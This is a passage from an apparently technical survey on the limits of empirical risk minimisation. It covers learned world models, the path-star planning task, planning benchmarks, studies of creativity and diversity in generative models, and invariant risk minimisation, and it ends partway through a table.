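A model can also plan well on ordinary problems even when its information about the world is inconsistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that each gave the origin, destination and then the turns of a taxi trip in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. For origin-destination pairs not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

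Checking whether each predicted turn is legal is a weak test of whether a model has learned the underlying map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picked columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore used two stricter tests. The first checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The second uses routes whose intersections or destinations differ, and checks whether the model recognises which continuations are valid after one route but not the other. A perfect score on each test is 1.

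They also introduced detours, replacing some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The last three columns give the share of routes that were still valid at different probabilities of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
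| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

For the first model, a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes that contained one. Its training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes that long would contain one. When the researchers used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, a drop about as large as the expected share of routes with a detour.

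Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors cannot explain the distortion.

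We would expect this from underspecification. Shortest paths rarely pass through places where a driver has taken a wrong turn, so a model with false streets there can have the same loss as one with the correct map. However, Vafa and colleagues did not retrain each model with different seeds, so their results don't show how many different maps the same pipeline could produce. They do show that ERM can produce a model that handles detours, since the random-walk model did so and was trained by next-token prediction like the other two. Random walks contain the kinds of turns that shortest paths leave out. The random-walk model also had more data, but scale alone can't explain its success. The model trained on altered street lengths had as many parameters as the random-walk model and about ten times as many training routes as the shortest-path model, yet it handled detours worst of the three.

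### A choice that a network cannot learn to make

The taxi models failed when something pushed them off familiar routes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task on which networks fail even on new examples of exactly the kind they trained on. The path-star task uses a graph in which several arms leave one central node. The network receives the list of edges in random order, the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. A small example has two arms:

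9→4, 5→8, 3→7, 5→1, 8→3, 1→9; start 5, goal 7.

The answer is 5, 8, 3, 7. The only decision is whether to go first to 8 or to 1, and working backwards from the goal is an easy way to make it. The edge into 7 comes from 3, the edge into 3 comes from 8, and 8 is next to the start.

Teacher forcing lets the network avoid this work on every later node. When it predicts the node after 8, its input already contains the correct beginning, "5, 8", so it can find the edge that starts with 8 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat doesn't work for the first node, because two edges start at 5.

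A network can score well on a token-by-token test by guessing the first node after the start and copying where it can. With two arms and 20 nodes per path, it gets the first of the 19 nodes after the start right half the time and the other 18 right every time, for an average accuracy of 97.4%. But when it writes the path by itself, it takes the wrong arm half the time.

In principle, the loss on the first node could still train the network to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is too weak, because working backwards takes several operations in a row and getting all but one right is usually no better than guessing. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. The later nodes could have guided the search, since each is an intermediate result of the backward calculation, but the network has already learned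 to predict them by copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan assume that a network must try such combinations blindly, but they acknowledge exceptions, such as tasks that a network can solve by many identical steps in parallel.

They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs for each combination of arm count and path length, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, got the whole path right.

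| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Trained without seeing the answer so far | Trained to write the path backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, accuracy stayed close to 1/d, where d is the number of arms, even though the network fitted its training graphs perfectly in every row except the last. A small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, failed in the same way. To check for copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a random first node and let them continue. Except on graphs with 20 arms, GPT-2 Large followed the arm containing that node to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

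The last two columns of the table show the results of two changes to the training. The first replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, so the network had nothing to copy from. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start, but the small transformer solved only the easiest graphs and Mamba solved none. In the second change, the network wrote the path from the goal to the start. Each node has only one edge leading into it, so the network had no choice to make at any step. Both changes also helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, and the second, which meant reversing the digits, helped more.

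The harm from copying is indirect. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, accuracy was still about 1/d. Copying hurts because it lets the network fit the examples that would otherwise have taught it to look ahead.

By strict definitions, the path-star failure is neither underspecification nor shortcut learning. Both terms describe models that pass an i.i.d. test, but models trained on the path-star task fail to write correct paths for new graphs from the training distribution. The model with the lowest possible risk would choose the right arm, but training does not produce that model. Within a single answer, the copying rule behaves like a shortcut, because it works when the network is given the correct previous nodes and fails when the network has to generate them itself.

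### Did the task show a limit of next-token prediction?

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that teacher forcing was at fault. Arvid Frydenlund, who first replied in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), agreed that the failure was real even for two arms of five nodes, but noted that hiding the revealed answer did not work consistently. In a second paper, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, challenged the conclusion. He generated new graphs throughout training so that the network could not memorise a fixed set, and standard training still failed. He then found several small changes that let small networks learn the task by ordinary next-token prediction:

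- hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes at random;
- sometimes asking for a node partway along an arm instead of the last one;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms.

Copying is still possible with the second and third of these changes. According to Frydenlund, all the changes work because they give the network easier versions of the backward search. For instance, if the target is two steps from the start, the network has to trace back only one edge. Once it has learned this, it can build on it for longer arms.

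Another of his experiments suggests that the task measures the ability to follow a chain of edges without writing it down, rather than planning. He trained networks to begin by listing the first node of every arm with the last node of that arm. They learned to identify the first and last nodes but usually failed to match them, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Matching the nodes involves no choice, since one only has to follow edges from one end of an arm to the other.

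Frydenlund concludes that the worry about next-token prediction is unfounded or extremely limited, and that the problem should be much smaller on more complex tasks. The first claim is well supported for the path-star task, because changing the examples was enough to make it learnable. The claim about more complex tasks goes further than his evidence, since he tested graphs with at most five arms and every method failed as the graphs grew. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues saw similar problems with scale on more general graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan's opposite view is equally speculative, since they ran no experiments on complex planning tasks and admit that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

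### From stacking blocks to unknown games

Tests of large language models show more directly how well these models plan. The best-known is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues presented in 2023. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of these problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up", but kept the rules the same, GPT-4's success rate dropped below 5%.

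Renaming is a stress test for planning because it doesn't change what the actions do. A program that searched for a plan using the stated rules would solve both versions equally well. GPT-4's drop in performance suggests that it relied on familiar words or on solutions it had seen, though strange words may also make the rules harder to follow.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave three newer models harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. Renaming still lowered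 all three models' scores, but less than it had lowered those of earlier models.

These problems state the rules in full, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does and how to win by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the best score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

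The September results depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Only the Standard score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models.

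The same model produced both September scores on the same day, so a lack of causal representations in its weights cannot explain the 37-point difference between them. The difference must come from how the software handled information during play. The rise since March is harder to explain because the models differ in size, data and training, and developers may also have trained some of them on similar games.

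### Errors, search and computing time

Several explanations for weak planning do not involve underspecification, shortcuts or missing causal representations. One is that small errors accumulate, as they might in long multiplications. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a model trained only on correct beginnings is not trained to recover from its own mistakes, so one error can cause more.

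Accumulated errors cannot explain the path-star results, because the models went wrong at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first node, it completed paths of 40 nodes with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with random errors showed that accumulated errors don't explain the distorted map of Manhattan either. Accumulated errors probably matter more in long tasks where each step is easy. A program that checks each step and goes back after a mistake can help in such tasks, but it can't make up for a model's inability to identify the right first step.

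The other main explanation, that a transformer has too few layers to work out a long plan before it answers, does not fit the path-star task, where the layers were sufficient. A network can combine pairs of neighbouring edges into jumps of two, pairs of those into jumps of four, and so on, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. Frydenlund proved that such a solution exists, although training does not produce it.

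Computation is a real limit on planning in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve every planning problem in a single pass, as Vompa and Tammet (2026) point out in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. They studied a related task, in which small transformers decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. The original problems contained shortcuts. For instance, a conclusion was more likely to be provable the more often it was mentioned. Vompa and Tammet removed most of this correlation by adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers.

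Combined with training on written-out proofs, the added pairs raised the accuracy of immediate answers by about 7 points on proofs of up to six steps, the range used in training, and by about 9 points on longer ones. Deeper networks that answered immediately were almost as accurate as networks that wrote out their steps, but writing out the steps was still necessary on proofs longer than those in training. Shortcuts and limited computation therefore both held these models back, and fixing one problem did not remove the other.

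### Do reasoning models refute the diagnosis?

The gains since 2024 rule out the strongest version of the claim, that a network pretrained by ERM can never plan well. It is still unclear whether training beyond ERM was necessary, because when developers built reasoning models, they introduced reinforcement learning and let the model write far more before answering at the same time.

ERM can teach a planning procedure if the training text shows the steps, but finished plans usually leave out the search that produced them. In the path-star task, each step only requires copying if the path is written backwards, and GPT-2 Large learned to do this almost perfectly by ordinary next-token prediction. A model that traced the path back from the goal in its working could then reverse it to give the answer. Vompa and Tammet's networks also learned to write out proofs by minimising the usual loss on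 worked examples.

Reinforcement learning might not have helped without the extra writing. Suppose a model must name the path immediately and earns a reward only if the whole path is right. It guesses the correct arm once in d attempts, and the update then makes the correct first node more probable for that graph. Under ERM, the loss on the first node already provides the same information, and that was not enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a similar doubt, noting that a model that gives the right plan almost no probability can hardly discover it from feedback on its answers. If the model can write freely before answering, it may sometimes trace the path backwards by chance, and the reward then reinforces those steps.

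The case for going beyond a fixed dataset is stronger when a model lacks information about the effects of its own actions. The cloned driver needed to learn what happens when it, rather than the expert, controls the brake. Researchers could add such cases to the recordings, for example by asking the expert what to do in situations the network had created, and then train the network on them by ERM. But they cannot collect those cases until the network has acted. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 faces the same problem in every new game, although it may only need to experiment while it plays, without changing its weights.

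## Do these limits explain weak creativity?

A plan either reaches its goal or doesn't, but a request for a joke or a research idea has no single right answer, so judging the results requires a definition of creativity that people can apply to each output. The usual definition has two criteria, novelty and value. Neither a random string of letters nor a copy of a Shakespeare sonnet meets both, because the string has no value and the sonnet isn't new.

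The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as in a pun or an analogy. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a set of rules, as when someone designs a logic puzzle or works out a consequence of a physical theory. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

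The natural test of whether a network's output is novel is whether it already occurs in the training data. This is hard to check when the training data includes much of the internet. A model can also give everyone the same new joke, so researchers often measure the diversity of its outputs as well.

### Puns as paths through a graph

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use small artificial tasks for which they know every training example and can check every output. They based these tasks partly on the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers.", which connects two unrelated words, "shoes" and "spies", through a third word related to both.

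| Task | What the network must generate | Kind of creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children of the same parent, then the parent | Combinational |
| Triangle discovery | Three nodes that all have edges to one another | Combinational |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of edges that form a line | Exploratory |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of edges that form a circle | Exploratory |

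In sibling discovery, a hidden graph has five parents with 500 children each. The network is trained only on example triplets of two siblings and their parent, and has to generate new ones. The parent is analogous to the punchline of a joke. In the two construction tasks, an output counts as new only if its edges come in a new order. Renaming the nodes is not enough, just as renaming the characters does not make a new plot.

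The researchers generate many outputs and calculate

score = (number of different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data) / (number of all outputs).

In one of their examples, three of eight triplets are incoherent and two copy the training data. The other three are new and coherent, but two of them are identical and count only once, so the score is 2/8. The score uses coherence in place of value.

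The easiest way to produce a triplet is to choose a parent and then two of its children. A network that works this way only has to learn which children belong to which parent, which is 5 × 500 = 2,500 facts. But the parent comes last in the text. Under teacher forcing, the network is given both children when it predicts the parent, so it can predict the node they share. As in the path-star task, this shortcut lets the network fit the training text without learning to plan ahead. It then has to learn which child can follow which, about 5 × 500² = 1.25 million pairs.

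Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expect next-token training to need much more data, not to fail completely. They get their larger figure by assuming that the network learns each pair separately. A network could also work out the first child's parent internally and pick another of that parent's children, which would again take only about 2,500 facts. The experiments suggest that networks don't easily learn to do this. Putting the parent first improved next-token training, as the argument implies. But next-token training still did much worse than training on several tokens at once, even when the multi-token method used the original order, so the position of the parent can't be the whole explanation.

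The team tested two kinds of multi-token training. Teacherless training hides the earlier part of the answer, and the team combined it with the ordinary loss. A text diffusion model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in the tokens over several steps. For Gemma, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, teacherless training raised the score on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the two discovery tasks. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size. Teacherless training helped that small GPT-2 much less or not at all.

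The networks trained on next tokens scored low mainly because they repeated their training examples. Multi-token training prevented this, but not simply by making the networks less able to memorise. One network trained this way reproduced its training data perfectly when given the random prefixes used in training, but generated new examples when given unfamiliar prefixes.

This failure doesn't fit any of the three limits well. The model with the lowest true risk would generate all correct triplets equally often, and most would be new because the training set contains only a small share of them. Next-token training did not produce that model from the available data. Teacherless training also minimises an average loss over a fixed sample, so changing the objective within ERM was enough to raise the score.

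It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary text. In a first test on news summarization, larger GPT-2 models with teacherless training produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but the gain was not always noticeable on another. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the skills their tasks require as necessary for creativity but far from sufficient.

### Randomness before the first word

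The variety in a language model's output usually comes from temperature sampling. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every position, including those where only one token makes sense.

Nagarajan and colleagues added randomness at the start of the input by attaching a meaningless random string to the front of each training example, then giving the trained network new random strings. The networks produced varied and original outputs even when each token generated was the most probable one, and longer prefixes worked better. Without such a prefix, Gemma scored almost zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept producing the same few outputs.

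The prefix may help by letting a network settle on one idea before it starts writing. Otherwise, it would have to calculate each next token's probability across many possible ideas. Nagarajan and colleagues say they do not understand why arbitrary strings provide useful randomness. The benefit for the small GPT-2 on the discovery tasks also depended on a common setting that limits sampling to the 50 most probable tokens, and the diffusion models did not benefit at all. A lack of variety can therefore come partly from how a model makes its random choices, and adding randomness differently can increase variety without a new loss function.

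### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues attribute weak creativity to how networks organise what they learn. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that a network has several mechanisms for one concept, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. "Entangled" means that a mechanism also affects unrelated things, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. In the ideal alternative, each concept has one mechanism that can vary independently, much like the mechanisms of a causal representation.

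Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users saw 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation. An algorithm then altered the parents' networks, occasionally adding neurons. The site set no target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

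Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of each pixel by gradient descent. The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. Because the only inputs are positions in the picture, the researchers could draw every hidden neuron's activity as an image. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early and later layers build on them. In the copy, the hidden layers contain an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the picture match only in the output.

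The team then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened and closed the mouth or made the skull wink, while the rest of it stayed recognisable. In the copy, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The copy might still represent the mouth or the symmetry by spreading each over a combination of neurons, so the researchers also looked at combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions. The difference between the networks remained.

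Both networks give the same colour for every pixel, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. This resembles underspecification, except that the difference appears only when somebody changes the weights.

The experiment does not show that gradient descent causes the disorder, because aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the method of changing the weights. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the algorithm behind Picbreeder evolved networks towards a fixed target picture. These networks had more neurons and connections than the ones Picbreeder users had found for the same pictures. Unlike the copy, the users' networks were also selected for responding well to changes, because users could continue a line only if altering its networks produced pictures they liked.

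Training on a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to represent symmetry as a rule. Kumar and colleagues think that training on thousands of different skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it, and they suggest testing this in future work.

Their evidence from large models is more anecdotal. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. It could also draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Separate mechanisms would explain these failures, but so would a lack of similar training examples or a strong tendency to produce grammatical sentences and normal ape hands.

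None of these examples measures creativity. People who want a new picture from an image generator usually change the prompt or the random starting point rather than its weights, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some image generators respond meaningfully to changes in their internal inputs. The link between fractured representations and weak creativity in large models is therefore still a conjecture.

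### New images from an imperfect fit

Image diffusion models give a reason to doubt that ERM's limits always reduce creativity. To train one, engineers add noise to images and have a network learn to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show that if the network learned this task perfectly from a finite training set, it could only reproduce its training images.

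At each step, the perfect network would move the current image x in the direction

Σᵢ Wᵢ (√a · xᵢ − x) / (1 − a),

apart from a known rescaling. Here xᵢ is a training image, and a rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image. Wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of xᵢ. Every training image therefore pulls on x, and the most probable one pulls hardest.

Suppose the training set consists of two single-pixel images, black (−1) and white (+1), and the current value is 0.2. The probability that the pixel started as white is 64% when a = 0.5 and 98% when a = 0.9. The pull towards white increases the pixel's value, which raises the probability further, and by the end the model has copied the white training image.

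Similarly, a language model that generates anything new has a higher training loss than one that only memorises, although its true risk may be much lower. Suppose the training set contains four different texts. A model that gives each a probability of one quarter has an average loss of ln 4, or 1.39 per text. If it reserves 10% of its probability for new texts and divides the rest equally, its loss rises to 1.49.

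Real diffusion models do produce new images, so something must keep them from the perfect solution. Kamb and Ganguli identify two inductive biases of convolutional networks. Locality means that the network decides how to change a pixel by looking only at a small area around it. Equivariance means that it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. They worked out what the best possible network would generate under each constraint:

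| Constraint | What the network generates |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Training images shifted to other positions |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches in any position |

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a network that processes areas of 3 × 3 pixels. Each pixel in a finished image must match the majority colour in the 3 × 3 square centred on it. This rules out a lone white pixel on a black background but permits stripes at least two pixels thick. On a grid with 32 rows, where the top and bottom rows count as neighbours, about 4.9 million images are possible with horizontal stripes alone.

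To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets of small images, including digits, clothes and faces. They gave the theory and each trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The median R² was between 0.89 and 0.96. The theory needs no training, but the researchers had to set the size of the visible area at each step to match the trained networks. For the more flexible network on faces, the version of the theory that assumes only locality matched best.

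The theory also reproduces a familiar flaw. Some of the networks generated trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves, often where the theory predicted. In the last steps of generation, the network uses only areas less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image develops into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For one such model, the theory's predictions had a median R² of 0.77 on 100 images. This is a partial success, since the theory of perfect memorisation reached 0.48 on the same images. The model often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a mosaic, and the theory does not explain how.

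The novelty of these networks' outputs comes from the inductive bias that keeps training from fully minimising the empirical risk. The outputs are weaker in value, because a mosaic of familiar patches can be new without making sense, and the networks have no way to keep track of the whole object. This gives some support to the view that missing representations limit creativity, although attention can apparently supply part of what is missing without a change to the training objective.

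### Does every chatbot write the same metaphor?

Evidence about language models mostly concerns the diversity of their answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

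When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, one with time as a river and the other with time as a weaver.

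*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these numbers lack a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the figures for answers to unrelated requests, which differ in subject and vocabulary anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The figure for all pairs comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety.

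| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to a language model | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters of embeddings | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But pairs this similar are still two to three times as common among all answers as among answers with different ideas.

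The metaphors are better evidence of repetition than the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 more recent models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Sculptors (18.4%), pickpockets (16.4%) and weavers (13.6%) were far less common, and many other images, such as trains and candles, were rarer still. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. However, time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

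Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that learned the distribution of human writing would also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even if people are more varied than models, ERM might not be the reason. Both teams mostly used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. If a model gave "river" a probability of 0.9 after "Time is a", this setting would remove every alternative, so "river" would be chosen every time. Later training can also reduce diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and others, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced less diverse outputs than supervised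 fine-tuning.

Changing the prompt had a clear but limited effect. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings covered. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good. The models had evidently learned alternatives that they rarely use by default.

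### Original results in mathematics

Repetitive answers matter less in mathematics, where one correct solution is enough however many attempts fail. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this in their 2023 system, FunSearch. A pretrained language model wrote many short programs that each constructed a candidate solution. A separate program scored the candidates, and the system added the best programs to the prompt as examples for the next round.

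One of the problems uses a grid with three positions in each dimension, where lines can wrap around the edges. The task is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check every group of three points, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgement.

This result refutes the claim that neural networks cannot contribute to anything original and valuable. It is an example of exploratory creativity, because the rules of the problem stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of what a language model can do alone, since the system tried a very large number of programs and discarded most of them. But the model's weights did not change during the search, so getting an original result did not require a new training objective.

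## Can a different training method avoid them?

If two models have the same i.i.d. risk, an i.i.d. sample gives no reason to prefer one over the other, so a training method that reliably picks the intended one must use other information. Researchers have used labels that mark a misleading cue, data from several places, and unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. Compositional risk minimisation instead adds an assumption about how attributes combine.

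Some changes to training add no information. Teacherless training, for example, only stops a network from copying parts of the answer. This can help when ordinary training fails to reach the model with the lowest risk, but it provides no evidence about which of several equally good models is the intended one.

### Data from several environments

Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that shuffling destroys useful information. For example, cows might have a green background in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This difference suggests that the background is an unreliable cue, but it can't be seen once the pictures are mixed.

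Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the data in separate environments, each collected under its own conditions. The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training has to solve this problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower risk Rₑ(w′∘Φ).

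Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Without the condition, this would be ERM with equal weight on each environment. The condition excludes features whose best classifier differs between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Coloured MNIST, where models trained by ERM learn to rely on the colour of the digits. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment, while shape matches it in 75% of images in all three. The best classifier based on colour should therefore be 80% confident in the first training environment and 90% confident in the second, which violates the condition. The best classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in both.

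Checking every possible classifier is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty if multiplying all the model's outputs by a slightly different number would reduce the risk in any environment:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an example where each label, shape and colour is coded as +1 or −1, the loss is the squared error. If the model predicts a × colour, the slope is 2a(a − 0.6) in environment 1 and 2a(a − 0.8) in environment 2, and only a = 0 makes both slopes zero. If it predicts a × shape, the slope is 2a(a − 0.5) in both environments, so a = 0.5 removes the penalty. The average risk is 0.51 for 0.7 × colour and 0.75 for 0.5 × shape, so λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh this difference.

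| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the result for grey images, although nobody had told it that colour was the problem.

Invariance can also help to identify causes. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 when the noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10, and 0.95 when the variance is 20. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both cases. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the predictions of the model that uses X₂ will be far off, but the model that uses only X₁ will work as before. Under the paper's assumptions, a predictor is invariant across all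 environments that valid interventions can produce only if it relies solely on the direct causes of Y. In practice, a learner sees only a few of those environments.

### When the invariance is accidental

With too few training environments, an unreliable combination of features can look invariant. For example, two background features, grass and sunlight, might both predict the label "cow", with average strengths of 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in another. Each feature varies, but their sum is 3 in both environments, so a classifier based on the sum satisfies IRM's condition. In a new environment with strengths of −2 and −1, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 2 would rule out that classifier, because the sum is 4 there.

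*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM when the observations are a linear mixture of the underlying features. It proves that, even with unlimited data from each environment, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's invariance condition and has a lower risk than the right one, so IRM selects it. The coloured digits meet the requirement, with two training environments and one varying feature. Ordinary photographs probably have far more varying features than there are environments available for training.

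Their result for non-linear mixtures is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs like those in the training environments and uses them everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty and matches the right predictor on nearly all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like a model trained by ERM, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. The construction proves that the IRM objective is itself underspecified, but not that gradient descent would find such a contrived predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments cover everything the model will be used on, ERM should do as well as IRM.

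*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the approximation in IRMv1 can also make it generalise worse than ERM, even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own examples. The coloured digits become such a problem if shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. As before, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. The table compares three weighted sums of shape and colour.

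| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Squared error in training | Squared error in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule that uses only shape | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
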